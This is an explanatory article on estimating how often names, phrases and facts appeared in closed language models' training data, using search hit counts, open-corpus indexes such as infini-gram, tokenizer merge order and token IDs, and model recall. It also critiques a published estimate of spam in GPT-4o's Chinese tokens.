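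The alternatives are limited. *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (Ten Houten, 2026) describes Staan, a new service from the search companies Qwant and Ecosia, but its index is still far from complete. Hit counts from a smaller index would need to be checked separately against open corpora, because the correlations in Deshmukh and colleagues' study apply to Google. *Google Web Search Service API Documentation Removed* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google briefly published instructions for another web search API in September, but the public cannot use it.

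Google lets approved researchers send 1,000 automated requests a day, according to a copy of its help page in GESIS's *Google Google Search Data Catalogue*. That is enough to look up 1,000 names, but far fewer facts. If the subject and object of a fact each have six names, covering every combination takes 36 queries, so the limit allows 27 facts a day. The researchers receive roughly the page that a browser would show. In a browser, Google has moved the estimated number of results into a menu and has tested removing it.

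### Dates, books and other languages

A search engine counts pages that are online today, while a model's training data stops at some earlier date. To see how much this matters, Deshmukh and colleagues limited their searches first to pages from before the end of 2018 and then to pages up to 2024. Only 39 phrases, under two percent, moved to a different frequency group, and the correlation between hits and three models' probabilities for the phrases changed by at most 0.005. This suggests that the date gap matters little for phrases like "the film" and "the Polish government", whose frequency changes slowly. The result may not hold for a politician who took office last month, whose hits may be a hundred times what they were when the developer collected the data.

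Pages also disappear from the web. In 2004, people competed to top Google's results for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine", and the British crawl of 2005 picked up so many of the contest pages that "nigritude" was one of the words whose counts Sharoff had to correct most. A search today would count only the contest pages still online.

Paywalls and licences can make search counts too high or too low. If a newspaper lets a search engine index its articles but blocks other crawlers, the hits will include text that the model never processed. If the developer has bought the newspaper's archive, the model may have processed articles that no search engine can find. Outsiders rarely know which applies to a given publisher, so names that appear mainly in subscription journals or trade newsletters are harder to rank than names from the open web.

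Some researchers use Google's public counts of short phrases in its digitized books, which make up more than six percent of all books ever published. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used these counts to predict the colours of everyday objects. In the books, "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana", since writers seldom mention what everyone knows. For objects with one typical colour, picking the most frequent colour phrase was right 44 percent of the time, while the largest GPT-3 model was right 82 percent of the time after being shown five examples. A model may therefore get a fact right even when a less typical one appears more often in print. An auditor who searches for one wording of a fact may miss most of the text from which a model could learn it.

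There is less evidence for languages other than English. Deshmukh and colleagues tested only English phrases, and He and colleagues kept only names spelled in basic Latin characters. Highly inflected languages need more searches per item than English, where Keller and Lapata already needed 36 queries per search engine to cover the forms of "fulfil obligation". Hit counts are also hard to compare across languages. In Kilgarriff's study, Google reported about 84 pages for every page in the German crawl, but 33 for every page in a similar Italian one. A German word with 84,000 hits and an Italian word with 33,000 would therefore each have appeared on about 1,000 crawled pages. These ratios change again if a developer keeps mostly English text.

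### From a ranking to a count

To turn hits into a count, an auditor would need a conversion factor for the hidden corpus. That factor depends on the corpus's size, languages, filters and date. The auditor could calculate it for an open corpus such as Dolma, but would then have to assume that the closed model's developer chose and cleaned its text in a similar way. The result would still be the number of pages containing the fact, not the number of times the model was exposed to it in training.

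Hit counts can be much less precise if they are only used to divide items into a few broad groups. Deshmukh and colleagues divided phrases into four groups by number of hits and asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, what kind of thing each phrase referred to. The model scored 39.9 out of 100 for the group with the fewest hits and 48.9 for the group with the most. Its scores for the two middle groups were almost the same, at 42.1 and 43.2. The rare phrases were also much longer, so frequency may not explain the whole gap between the lowest and highest scores.

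Search hit counts are most useful to an auditor of a closed model when the differences between them are very large. If one person's name gets ten million hits and another's gets ten thousand, and both people were well known before the model's training cutoff, the first name almost certainly appeared more often in the training data. But the auditor can't tell from the hits whether the second name appeared 50 times or 5,000.

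## Exact counts in open corpora

Anyone can count a string exactly in an open corpus and get the same answer each time, whereas search engine totals are rough and change from day to day. Reading all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo-mix for every query would take far too long, so the counting tools sort or index the text in advance.

### How an index counts a string

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a tool that counts a string in a trillion-token corpus in about 20 milliseconds. It uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Take a corpus of nine words, "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", and number the words from 0:

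| Row | Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 7 | cat ran |
| 3 | 1 | cat saw the dog and … |
| 4 | 4 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 8 | ran |
| 6 | 2 | saw the dog and … |
| 7 | 6 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 0 | the cat saw the … |
| 9 | 3 | the dog and the … |

Sorting has put all the occurrences of "the cat" in neighbouring rows, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last. It finds each with a binary search, which repeatedly checks the middle row and discards the half that cannot contain the target. To find the first match, the program checks row 5. "Ran" comes before "the cat" in the alphabet, so the program discards rows 1 to 5. Row 7, in the middle of the remaining rows, is a match, so the first match is row 6 or row 7. Row 6 is not a match, so the first match is row 7. The search for the last match also checks rows 5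 and 7, then finds a match in row 8 and none in row 9. The last match is therefore row 8, and the count is 8 − 7 + 1 = 2.

Doubling the corpus adds only one step to each search. Searching a single list of OLMo-mix's 4.6 trillion positions would take about 42 steps. The length of the string also has little effect on search time. In RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, searches for strings of 5 tokens and of 1,000 tokens both took an average of 19 milliseconds. The main drawback is storage, because the index needs two bytes for each token and five for its entry in the suffix array, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo-mix.

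Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the index to 0.44 times the size of the text. They used an *FM-index*, a compressed structure common in genetics software. It records the character that comes just before each row of the sorted list. For "banana", with $ marking the end, the list looks like this:

| Row | Sorted text | Preceding character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | a |
| 2 | a$ | n |
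| 3 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | na$ | a |
| 7 | nana$ | a |

To count "ana", the program works backwards from the last letter. Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a", and their preceding characters are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. These are the first two n's in the right-hand column, and they correspond to the first two rows that begin with "n", rows 6 and 7. The n's keep their order because putting the same letter in front of two texts does not change their alphabetical order. Rows 6 and 7 are both preceded by "a", so "ana" occurs twice. The program used only the first letters of the middle column, which it can work out from a tally of how often each letter occurs, so the index can leave that column out.

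The compressed index is slower. In DCLM-baseline, a large corpus of filtered web pages, counting a 10-character string takes 0.4 seconds and counting a 1,000-character string takes 25 seconds. Searching for two strings together is impractical, so the tool cannot provide co-occurrence counts. It matches characters rather than words, so a search for "Smith" also counts every "Smithsonian".

### What the public indexes cover

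Anyone can query infini-gram and infini-gram mini over the internet. The sizes below come from each service's documentation page, titled *API Endpoint*.

| Corpus | Size | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-mix | 4.58 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion tokens | both |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| The Pile | 0.38 trillion tokens | both |
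| C4 | 0.20 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 | 65 terabytes of text | infini-gram mini |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and the source of most of the other corpora in the table. Including the seven monthly crawls, infini-gram mini covers 83 terabytes, which Liu (2025) describes in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* as the largest searchable body of text in the open-source community. Its newest pages date from July 2025, so the indexes are of little use for facts about people who became famous in 2026.

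### Counting documents, pairs and people

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an *inverted index*, which lists the documents that contain each word, to search ten corpora totaling 35 terabytes. The index is convenient for counting documents that contain two names, although some documents are very long. The longest in the Pile is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens.

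Infini-gram can also count how often two strings appear within 100 tokens of each other, a default limit that users can raise to 1,000. If one string has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates the number of pairs from a random sample of those matches.

None of these tools can show when in training a model processed a passage, and that timing affects how much of the passage the model retains. Merullo and colleagues therefore searched the batches of text that OLMo processed, in their original order. This gave them counts for any point in training, but searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors about a day.

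Counting every reference to a person or organization takes more than string matching. An article about the quarterback Josh Allen may call his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team", and may also use "Buffalo" for the city. *Entity linking* software uses the surrounding words to identify what a name refers to, and *coreference* software connects phrases like "the team" to an earlier name. In *LMEnt*'s tests, combining the two did better than string search for 66 to 80 percent of entities, depending on which string search method it was compared with. More than 97 percent of the passages it returned were about the right entity, compared with as few as 27 percent for string searches that included aliases. Adding aliases can therefore bring in more wrong passages than right ones.

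Entity linking is hard to scale up. Annotating the 3.6 billion tokens of *LMEnt* took eight high-end GPUs five days. At that speed, the same GPUs would need about 17 years to annotate OLMo-mix. Nishida and colleagues linked entities in the Pile but in only a 10 percent sample of OLMo-mix. A sample that small often misses rare names. An entity with ten mentions scattered at random through the corpus has a 35 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. Even an entity in the sample can get a count of zero if the software fails to recognize its name.

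### Why a count is a floor

An exact count of a passage is a minimum, because it leaves out copies with small differences. Nik Khah extended twelve passages from six novels one word at a time, from 6 words to 40. Most passages kept the same count throughout, which suggests that the corpus holds whole copies of the books. For a few, the count fell about tenfold past 25 words, where formatting differs between copies, and for one it fell to zero by 10 words. Nik Khah settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to be unique to one book and short enough to match despite most formatting differences.

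An exact search for a quotation also misses misquotations. Nik Khah changed a word or two in each of twelve famous lines to make sentences that should not exist, but two of them were in the corpus because people had written them.

Later training stages can add exposures that the count omits. The OLMo-2 models finish pretraining on a separate mix that the OLMo-mix index does not cover. Infini-gram also has indexes for the instruction-tuned versions of some OLMo models. The one for the 32-billion-parameter model holds about 35 billion more tokens than the OLMo-mix index, presumably from these later stages.

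The count is not a lower bound if the model did not process the whole corpus, as with the larger Olmo 3 model, or if a count for a name includes namesakes.

The number of times a question appears in a corpus is also a poor guide to how often its answer appears. Xu and colleagues cut each test question, or the accompanying passage in reading tests, into overlapping 50-character pieces and flagged the item if at least 80 percent of its pieces occurred in a corpus. They then had a language model read the matching text. In the January 2025 crawl, 58 percent of the flagged items appeared with the answer in the same form as in the test, and 30 percent appeared with no correct answer.

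### When a count comes back as zero

A count of zero may mean only that the query failed. If the service is down, overloaded or unable to read the query, it returns no count, and a poorly written script may record that as a zero. Nik Khah started each batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and discarded the batch if the count was zero. An auditor who searches for pairs of names also needs to test a pair known to appear together, because sampling can produce false zeros. According to infini-gram's documentation, a search for passages that contain both "birds" and "oil" may return zero because the sampled matches for one word may all lack the other.

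A string that is truly absent from one corpus may still appear in another. If copies were scattered at random, a string that averaged three copies per 4.6 trillion tokens, the size of OLMo-mix, would still be absent from OLMo-mix 5 percent of the time. At the same rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 10 copies. Real copies tend to cluster, so a count of zero is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

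### How much corpora disagree

Web crawls made a month apart can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues flagged 2.7 percent of the passages they checked from SQuAD, a reading test, in the January 2025 crawl and 33 percent in the February one. For questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the figure fell from 11.9 percent to 4.0 percent. One website that republishes a test can probably account for most of this difference, and a single crawl may or may not include that site.

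Filtering pages also changes how often words appear in a corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared four open corpora with the vocabulary of ten benchmarks. All four contained nearly every benchmark word, but in different proportions. The word frequencies of FineWeb-Edu, which favours educational pages, were closest to those of the science tests, while C4's were closer to those of two tests of everyday situations. Random samples from the same corpus matched the benchmarks almost equally well, so chance does not explain the differences between corpora.

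Individual sentences vary more. For each of 747 sentences from six novels, Nik Khah divided the number of copies in OLMo-mix by the number in the Pile. The ratio was 0.44 at the 10th percentile and 12 at the 90th. OLMo-mix is 11.9 times the size of the Pile, so a sentence with the same relative frequency in both would have a ratio of 11.9. Relative to corpus size, roughly nine in ten of these sentences are therefore rarer in OLMo-mix, and the one at the 10th percentile is 27 times rarer. The likely reason is that the Pile includes two large collections of books, while OLMo-mix consists mostly of DCLM-baseline's web pages.

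Dividing by corpus size changes every ratio by the same factor, so it does not reduce the spread or change the rank correlation between the two sets of counts, which stays at 0.15. Most of the variation is between novels, so the 27-fold figure depends heavily on which six Nik Khah chose.

Frequencies in the two corpora are much closer for famous text. I compared twelve well-known lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies in OLMo-mix. After adjusting for corpus size, they ranged from about half as common in OLMo-mix as in the Pile to three times as common, a sixfold spread. Twelve lines are too few for precise percentiles, but a widely quoted line should be common in almost any large collection of English text.

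### Converting a count to a closed corpus

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how often two sentences appear in a closed corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. One is from the middle of *Moby-Dick* and the other is from the Sherlock Holmes stories. The auditor first divides Nik Khah's counts by the size of each corpus. Both sizes must come from the same tokenizer, because the Pile has 383 billion tokens under Llama 2's tokenizer and only 286 billion under the rule that Elazar and colleagues used. With Llama 2's, the calculation is:

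| | *Moby-Dick* | Sherlock Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in OLMo-mix | about 100 | 5 |
| Copies in the Pile | about 10 | 14 |
| Copies per billion tokens, OLMo-mix | 0.022 | 0.0011 |
| Copies per billion tokens, the Pile | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Estimate for 15 trillion tokens, from OLMo-mix | 330 | 16 |
| Estimate for 15 trillion tokens, from the Pile | 390 | 550 |

Conversion removes almost all of the tenfold difference for *Moby-Dick*, but it increases the small difference for Sherlock Holmes to a factor of 33. An auditor who compared only raw counts would have wrongly trusted the Sherlock Holmes pair.

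Raw counts can also make a common phrase's frequency in two corpora look more similar than it is. The documentation pages list 2.3 million occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama and 3.2 million in DCLM-baseline. That is about 1,700 per billion tokens in RedPajama and 740 in DCLM-baseline, so the phrase is relatively more frequent in RedPajama even though it occurs fewer times there.

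The range of 330 to 390 for *Moby-Dick* is narrower than the evidence supports, because two corpora can agree by chance. Across Nik Khah's sentences, the middle 80 percent of ratios extend about fivefold on either side of their midpoint. Widening both ranges fivefold at each end gives roughly 60 to 2,000 copies of the *Moby-Dick* sentence and 3 to 2,900 of the Sherlock Holmes one. These wider ranges are a rule of thumb, not confidence intervals, because a closed corpus may differ from both open corpora more than they differ from each other. The closed corpus's size is also a guess, and if it has 30 trillion tokens, all these numbers double.

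### Why a closed corpus may differ more

Deduplication could lower the estimates sharply. Most copies of *Moby-Dick* online come from a few digital editions, so removing exact and near-duplicates might leave only a handful of the 330. For Olmo 3, removing exact duplicates alone cut the number of documents by two-thirds. C4 has no exact duplicate documents, but Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, because its developers deliberately repeated some sources. Some of the 14 copies of the Sherlock Holmes sentence may be such repeats.

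Upweighting has the opposite effect, and it may not show up in a count if the developer applies it only during training. Under Olmo 3's rules, which allow up to seven uses of a page, 390 copies in the filtered crawl could become anywhere from zero to about 2,700 exposures, depending on how the quality classifier ranked the pages. Under K2-V2's recipe, a document's weight grows much more slowly than its number of duplicates, which would narrow the gap in exposures between famous and obscure passages.

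Developers also train on text that no public crawl contains. According to a US federal court's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic bought and scanned millions of print books for a library that it drew on for training. One scanned copy would not noticeably change the estimate for *Moby-Dick*, but it could be the corpus's only full copy of a recent novel that exists online only in short quotations. An auditor who searched every open index for an unquoted sentence from that novel would find nothing. Licensed archives of newspapers and journals create the same problem.

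Synthetic rewriting in the form of question-and-answer pairs like Olmo 3's adds exposures to a fact without adding copies of any particular sentence. An auditor can find such text in an open corpus by searching for pairs of names, but can't tell how much of it was generated by a developer that keeps its corpus closed, or which facts that text covers.

Counting in several open corpora at least shows how much the answer depends on the choice of corpus. The corpora should be as different as possible: DCLM-baseline and OLMo-mix will nearly always agree because they share most of their text, while C4 and the Pile come from different selections of sources. If one name is a hundred times as common as another in all of them, it was probably more common in the closed corpus too. If the order of the two names changes between open corpora, the counts give no basis for ranking them in the closed one.

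## Tokenizer vocabularies as a record of frequency

A closed model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, comes from the model's own developer, unlike the text in open corpora. Developers create the tokenizer by running an algorithm on a sample of text, ideally one that resembles the model's training data. The result depends on frequencies in that unpublished sample. Many developers publish the tokenizer so that customers can work out what a request will cost, which also lets outsiders inspect it without querying the model.

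### How byte-pair encoding works

Nearly all current models use *byte-pair encoding*. The algorithm splits the sample into words and each word into bytes, which for English are single letters. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces and joins that pair into a new token wherever it occurs. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen, such as 200,000 tokens.

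Suppose the sample contains "the" six times, "that" three times, "then" twice and "cat" once:

| Step | Merge | Occurrences of the pair | Next most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 11 | h + e (8) |
| 2 | th + e | 8 | a + t (4) |
| 3 | a + t | 4 | th + a (3) |
| 4 | th + at | 3 | the + n (2) |
| 5 | the + n | 2 | c + at (1) |
| 6 | c + at | 1 | none |

Developers publish the merges but not the counts. The order of the merges still shows relative frequency, because each merge joined the most frequent pair at its step, and the counts never rise from one step to the next. Tokens usually get their ID numbers in this order, so a low ID means a frequent string. If the developer had stopped after four merges, an outsider could see that "that" was a token and "cat" was not, and would correctly guess that "cat" was rarer.

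The absence of a token is weaker evidence. The string "he" occurs eight times in this sample, as often as "the", but it never becomes a token because step 1 joins every "h" to the "t" before it.

### Estimating the mix of data

The order of merges depends on what kinds of text the developer used and in what proportions. GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break at step 52, which would be very unlikely without a lot of computer code in the sample. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this kind of clue into a method for estimating the proportions. For each step they wrote down the inequality

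Σ αᵢ cᵢ(*m*) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(*p*)

where αᵢ is the unknown share of category *i*, *m* is the pair that the tokenizer merged, *p* is any other pair, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in a sample of category *i* after all the earlier merges.

Suppose a tokenizer was trained on a mix of English and code, and *a* is the English share. In samples of equal size, "t + h" occurs 30 times in English and 4 times in code, while the semicolon pair occurs 0 and 20 times. If the tokenizer merged "t + h" first, then 30*a* + 4(1 − *a*) must be at least 20(1 − *a*), so *a* is at least 0.35. If it next merged the semicolon pair ahead of a pair that occurs 15 times in English and 3 in code, *a* is at most 0.53. These two merges put the English share between 35 and 53 percent, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges. Because of sampling noise, no mix satisfies every inequality, so Hayase and colleagues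 used a linear program to find the mix with the smallest total violation.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers that they had trained on known mixtures. For ten languages, the typical error works out to about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guessing. The error was larger for five kinds of text, such as books, web pages and code, at about 1.3 points, because different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers trained the tokenizers on web pages but took their comparison samples from Wikipedia. An auditor of a closed model also has to use samples that only resemble the real data.

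For commercial tokenizers they estimated these shares, in percent:

| Tokenizer | English | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 34.2 | 62.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8 | 57.5 | 3.7 |

The GPT-2 result agrees with OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data to be English only. For its first Llama model, Meta reported that 82 percent of the training data came from web crawls and 4.5 percent from books, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's data was 11.3 percent web and 23.1 percent books. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix from the model. Llama 3's tokenizer is even less informative about Meta's data, since its first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's.

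An auditor could use these shares to adjust counts from open corpora, for example by giving less weight to Chinese text if the closed corpus seems to contain little of it. The shares can't show how often any particular name occurred.

### From a token's ID to a frequency

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often single strings appeared in training data. They studied GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens, those with at least three characters. Experts classified 46.6 percent of these as "polluted", mostly because they came from pornography or gambling sites. Many of OpenAI's later models, including GPT-5, use the same tokenizer.

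Hayase and colleagues put the Chinese share of the data for GPT-4's older tokenizer at 0.0 percent, to one decimal place. With so little Chinese text, hardly any long Chinese string, polluted or not, could have become a token. This could explain why the tokenizer had no polluted tokens, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that cleaner data may be the reason.

To get from an ID to a frequency, Zhang and colleagues first trained tokenizers on open corpora, where they could count every token. They plotted the logarithm of each token's frequency against the logarithm of its ID. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, which would put the points on a straight line. The real points form a band, so the researchers fitted three lines to it with *quantile regression*, which places a chosen fraction τ of the points below the line. The method charges a penalty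 of τ for each unit by which a point lies above the line and 1 − τ for each unit by which it lies below. At τ = 0.5 the two penalties are equal and the line runs through the middle of the band. At τ = 0.999 a point above the line costs 999 times as much as one equally far below it, so the line rises until almost no points are above it. Each line corresponds to a formula of the form

frequency = *A* × ID^*B*

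where *B* is negative. The middle line gives the estimate, and the outer lines give its bounds.

The researchers then used bounds from one corpus to predict the frequencies of polluted tokens in another. In most cases, between 96 and 99.8 percent of the frequencies fell within the bounds. The exception was Dolma, where bounds from the other three corpora captured only 60 to 69 percent. Dolma's frequencies are more spread out than those of the other corpora, and an auditor cannot know whether a closed corpus is similar. The high rates for the other corpora are also weak evidence that the middle line is accurate, because the outer lines are meant to enclose nearly every token.

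Zhang and colleagues did check the middle line on mC4, a multilingual web corpus. They estimated that 3.13 percent of its Chinese text was polluted, and the true figure was 2.14 percent. The estimate was about half too high, which is good for this kind of work. But it is a total over many tokens, whose errors partly cancel, and that cannot happen in an estimate for a single token. The estimates for individual categories of pollution were worse than the total.

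### Testing the GPT-4o estimate

Zhang and colleagues' main result concerns a single token, the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film performer, which has ID 185,946. From this ID, they estimated that the name made up 0.000085 percent of the data. They then collected web pages that contain the name, measured the name's share of those pages, and divided their estimate by that share. They concluded that pages related to the performer make up about 0.5 percent of the data.

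It is not clear what this is 0.5 percent of. The abstract refers to GPT-4o's training data, while the introduction refers to its Chinese training data. The formula behind the estimate also divides by Chinese tokens only. By Hayase and colleagues' estimate, Chinese was just 0.8 percent of the tokenizer's data, so the two readings differ by a factor of 125:

| Reading | Share of all data | Share of Chinese data |
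|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent of all data | 0.5 percent | about 60 percent |
| 0.5 percent of Chinese data | 0.004 percent | 0.5 percent |

Zhang and colleagues' check supports the first reading. They mixed the performer's pages into the Pile, which is mostly English, at 0.5 percent of the total, and trained a new tokenizer. The performer's name got ID 181,497, close to the real one, while shares well above or below 0.5 percent gave clearly different IDs. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper, but it tests the pages' share of all the data.

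A rough calculation from Zipf's law also favours the first reading. In a vocabulary of 200,000, the token in position 185,946 should make up about 0.00004 percent of all tokens. The name is 15 bytes long, roughly three times the length of an average token, so it should make up a little over 0.0001 percent of all bytes, which is close to the published 0.000085 percent.

The first reading, though, implies that pages mentioning one performer made up about 60 percent of all the Chinese text. Either that text was extraordinarily bad, or at least one of the two estimates is far off.

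The choice of pages may be the estimate's main weakness. Dividing 0.000085 percent by 0.5 percent gives the name's share of the pages that Zhang and colleagues collected, about 0.017 percent. If that is a share of bytes, the name occurred once in every 88,000 bytes, or about 29,000 Chinese characters, which is very long for a web page. If the pages in OpenAI's sample were a tenth as long and each mentioned her once, the same frequency would imply that they made up 0.05 percent of the sample, not 0.5 percent. The mixing experiment can't rule this out because it used the same pages.

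Zhang and colleagues also state that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite form of "hello" with ID 188,633. This is surprising, because the two IDs differ by only 1.4 percent and similar IDs should mean similar frequencies. Their formula for the share of a category *C* explains the discrepancy:

share of *C* = Σ *F*(*t*) *S*(*t*) over tokens in *C* ÷ Σ *F*(*t*) *S*(*t*) over all Chinese tokens

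Here *F* is a token's estimated frequency and *S* is its size in bytes. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so the five-character name counts for 15 bytes and the two-character greeting for 6. Even if both appeared equally often, the name's share would be 2.5 times as large.

The rest of the calculation is not in their paper. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, fitted a similar formula to a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens and found that frequency was inversely proportional to the ID raised to the power of 2.764. With that exponent, the name would be 1.04 times as frequent as the greeting, and multiplying that by 2.5 gives 2.6. With Zipf's exponent of 1, the result is 2.54. The published ratio is therefore almost certainly a ratio of bytes. The name appears between 1 and 4 percent more often than the greeting, a difference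 far too small to matter given the width of the band.

The choice of denominator also has a large effect in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that puts the polluted share of mC4's Chinese text at 25.4 percent, about twelve times the earlier true figure. The main reason is probably that the study counts only tokens with three or more Chinese characters, which leaves out most ordinary words.

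The follow-up method requires access to the corpus, so it can't be used on a closed one. To speed up audits of very large corpora, the researchers trained a tokenizer on a 0.25 percent sample of a corpus, which ran 148 times faster than using all of it. The sample recovered 77 percent of the full run's tokens, and the estimated shares of the pollution categories had a relative error of 4.25 percent. Across the Chinese parts of eleven open corpora, the polluted share ranged from 0.5 percent in WuDao to 83 percent in OSCAR. In Common Crawl, it was 35 percent in a 2024 snapshot and 80 percent in one from 2026. Because the range is so wide, we can infer almost nothing about how polluted OpenAI's Chinese data was from the fact that it used web pages. The strange tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary are good evidence that the tokenizer's sample contained a lot of spam, but the figure of 0.5 percent is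 not reliable.

### Tokens that the model hardly saw

Even a correct estimate would apply to the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. The clearest evidence of this is *under-trained tokens*, which are in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's vocabulary. Models may respond to such tokens with nonsense or fail to repeat them.

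Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in training, in open-weight models. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every training step. If a token never appears, nothing counteracts the shrinking and its embedding ends up near zero. Land and Bartolo picked out the 2 percent of tokens that looked most under-trained, and confirmed a token if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent when asked to repeat it.

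The number of tokens confirmed as under-trained depended heavily on whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same data. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and 10 of its 993 candidate tokens were under-trained. OLMo v1.7 used the same tokenizer but trained on different text, and had 178 under-trained tokens. An auditor who estimated frequencies from OLMo's token IDs would be estimating frequencies in the Pile rather than in OLMo's training data.

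GPT-4o has similar trouble with its polluted tokens. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to repeat Chinese tokens, it succeeded with 96 percent of normal ones and 54 percent of polluted ones. They think the model saw the spam in its main training run but not in later stages. OpenAI may instead have made the tokenizer from raw web text and then filtered out most of the spam before training the model. In that case, even a well-supported figure of 0.5 percent would greatly overstate how often the model saw the spam.

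GPT-4o's weights are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its embeddings. But the open-weight model gpt-oss uses an extended version of the same tokenizer, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, uses gpt-oss's weights to argue that GPT-5 trained on phrases from adult websites. If so, the filtering was at least incomplete. A reader objected that the size of an embedding reflects many factors besides frequency, and that the argument depends on a type of weight decay that OpenAI may not have used.

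That objection has some merit, because Land and Bartolo found that the size of input embeddings was not useful for an early OLMo model trained without weight decay. For OLMo v1.7, however, their measures tracked how many times each token appeared in training across ten orders of magnitude. An auditor with a model's weights may therefore learn more about its training data from the embeddings than from the order of the merges.

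### Which strings become tokens

In most tokenizers, merges cannot cross the boundary between two words, so "Caroline Bright" could not be a single token however often it appeared, although "Caroline" could. Chinese is an exception because it is written without spaces between words, so whole names and advertising slogans could enter GPT-4o's vocabulary. For English, the method can provide counts for single words and parts of words, but not for most full names and never for a fact that links two people.

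The string must also be very common. By Zipf's law, the last token in a vocabulary of 200,000 would appear roughly 400 times per billion tokens. Caroline Bright's full name appears 0.16 times per billion tokens in the Pile, so it would be more than 2,000 times too rare to get its own token even if merges could cross spaces.

A token is evidence that a string occurred many times, but not that it occurred in many documents. One source can repeat an otherwise rare string often enough for it to pass the threshold. Land and Bartolo, for example, traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, a code model, to a single document in the tokenizer's public training data that repeated a nonsense variable name.

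This weakness allows a membership test for whole websites. Tong and colleagues trained tokenizers on a random half of 4,133 websites from C4 and looked for tokens that tended to appear only when a particular site was in the data. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test had an AUC of 0.771. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) raised this to 0.875 by measuring how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens. Comparing the order of merges was no better than guessing, because one site hardly changes the order of common strings. Both teams could train comparison tokenizers on other samples from the same pool of websites, but an auditor of a closed model would have to guess what that pool was.

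The tokenizer's sample can also be tiny compared with the training data. According to Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, DeepSeek trained the tokenizer for its V3 and R1 models on 24 gigabytes of text, around five billion tokens. Multiplying a frequency from that sample by the size of the full corpus gives a correct count only if the developer drew the sample evenly from the corpus and did not later filter, repeat or add text. Developers rarely publish enough to check either condition.

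## Estimates from recall and internal representations

The trained model is a more direct source of evidence than its tokenizer, because its answers and weights depend on the text it was trained on. The easiest measurement is the probability the model assigns to a name in a sentence where the name belongs. A name that appeared often in training should get a higher probability.

### The probability of a name

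Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on the English phrases they had looked up on Google. They had a Llama model write ten sentences containing each phrase, blanked out the phrase, and averaged the probability that another model assigned to the phrase in the gap. The rank correlation between this average and the number of Google hits was 0.897 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.885 for BERT, and 0.716 for BART. BERT and BART are older models designed to fill in missing words.

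Merullo and colleagues got much worse results when they used recall to estimate how often names like "The Beatles" occurred in OLMo's training data. They gave models prompts such as "John Lennon is a lead singer of" and recorded the log probability of the correct answer and how often the model got it right. Estimates based on these two measurements were barely better than always guessing the average.

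The likely reason for the difference is the length of the phrases. A model gives a probability to one token at a time, so the probability of a phrase in a context *C* is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | *C*) = P(t₁ | *C*) × P(t₂ | t₁, *C*) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, *C*)

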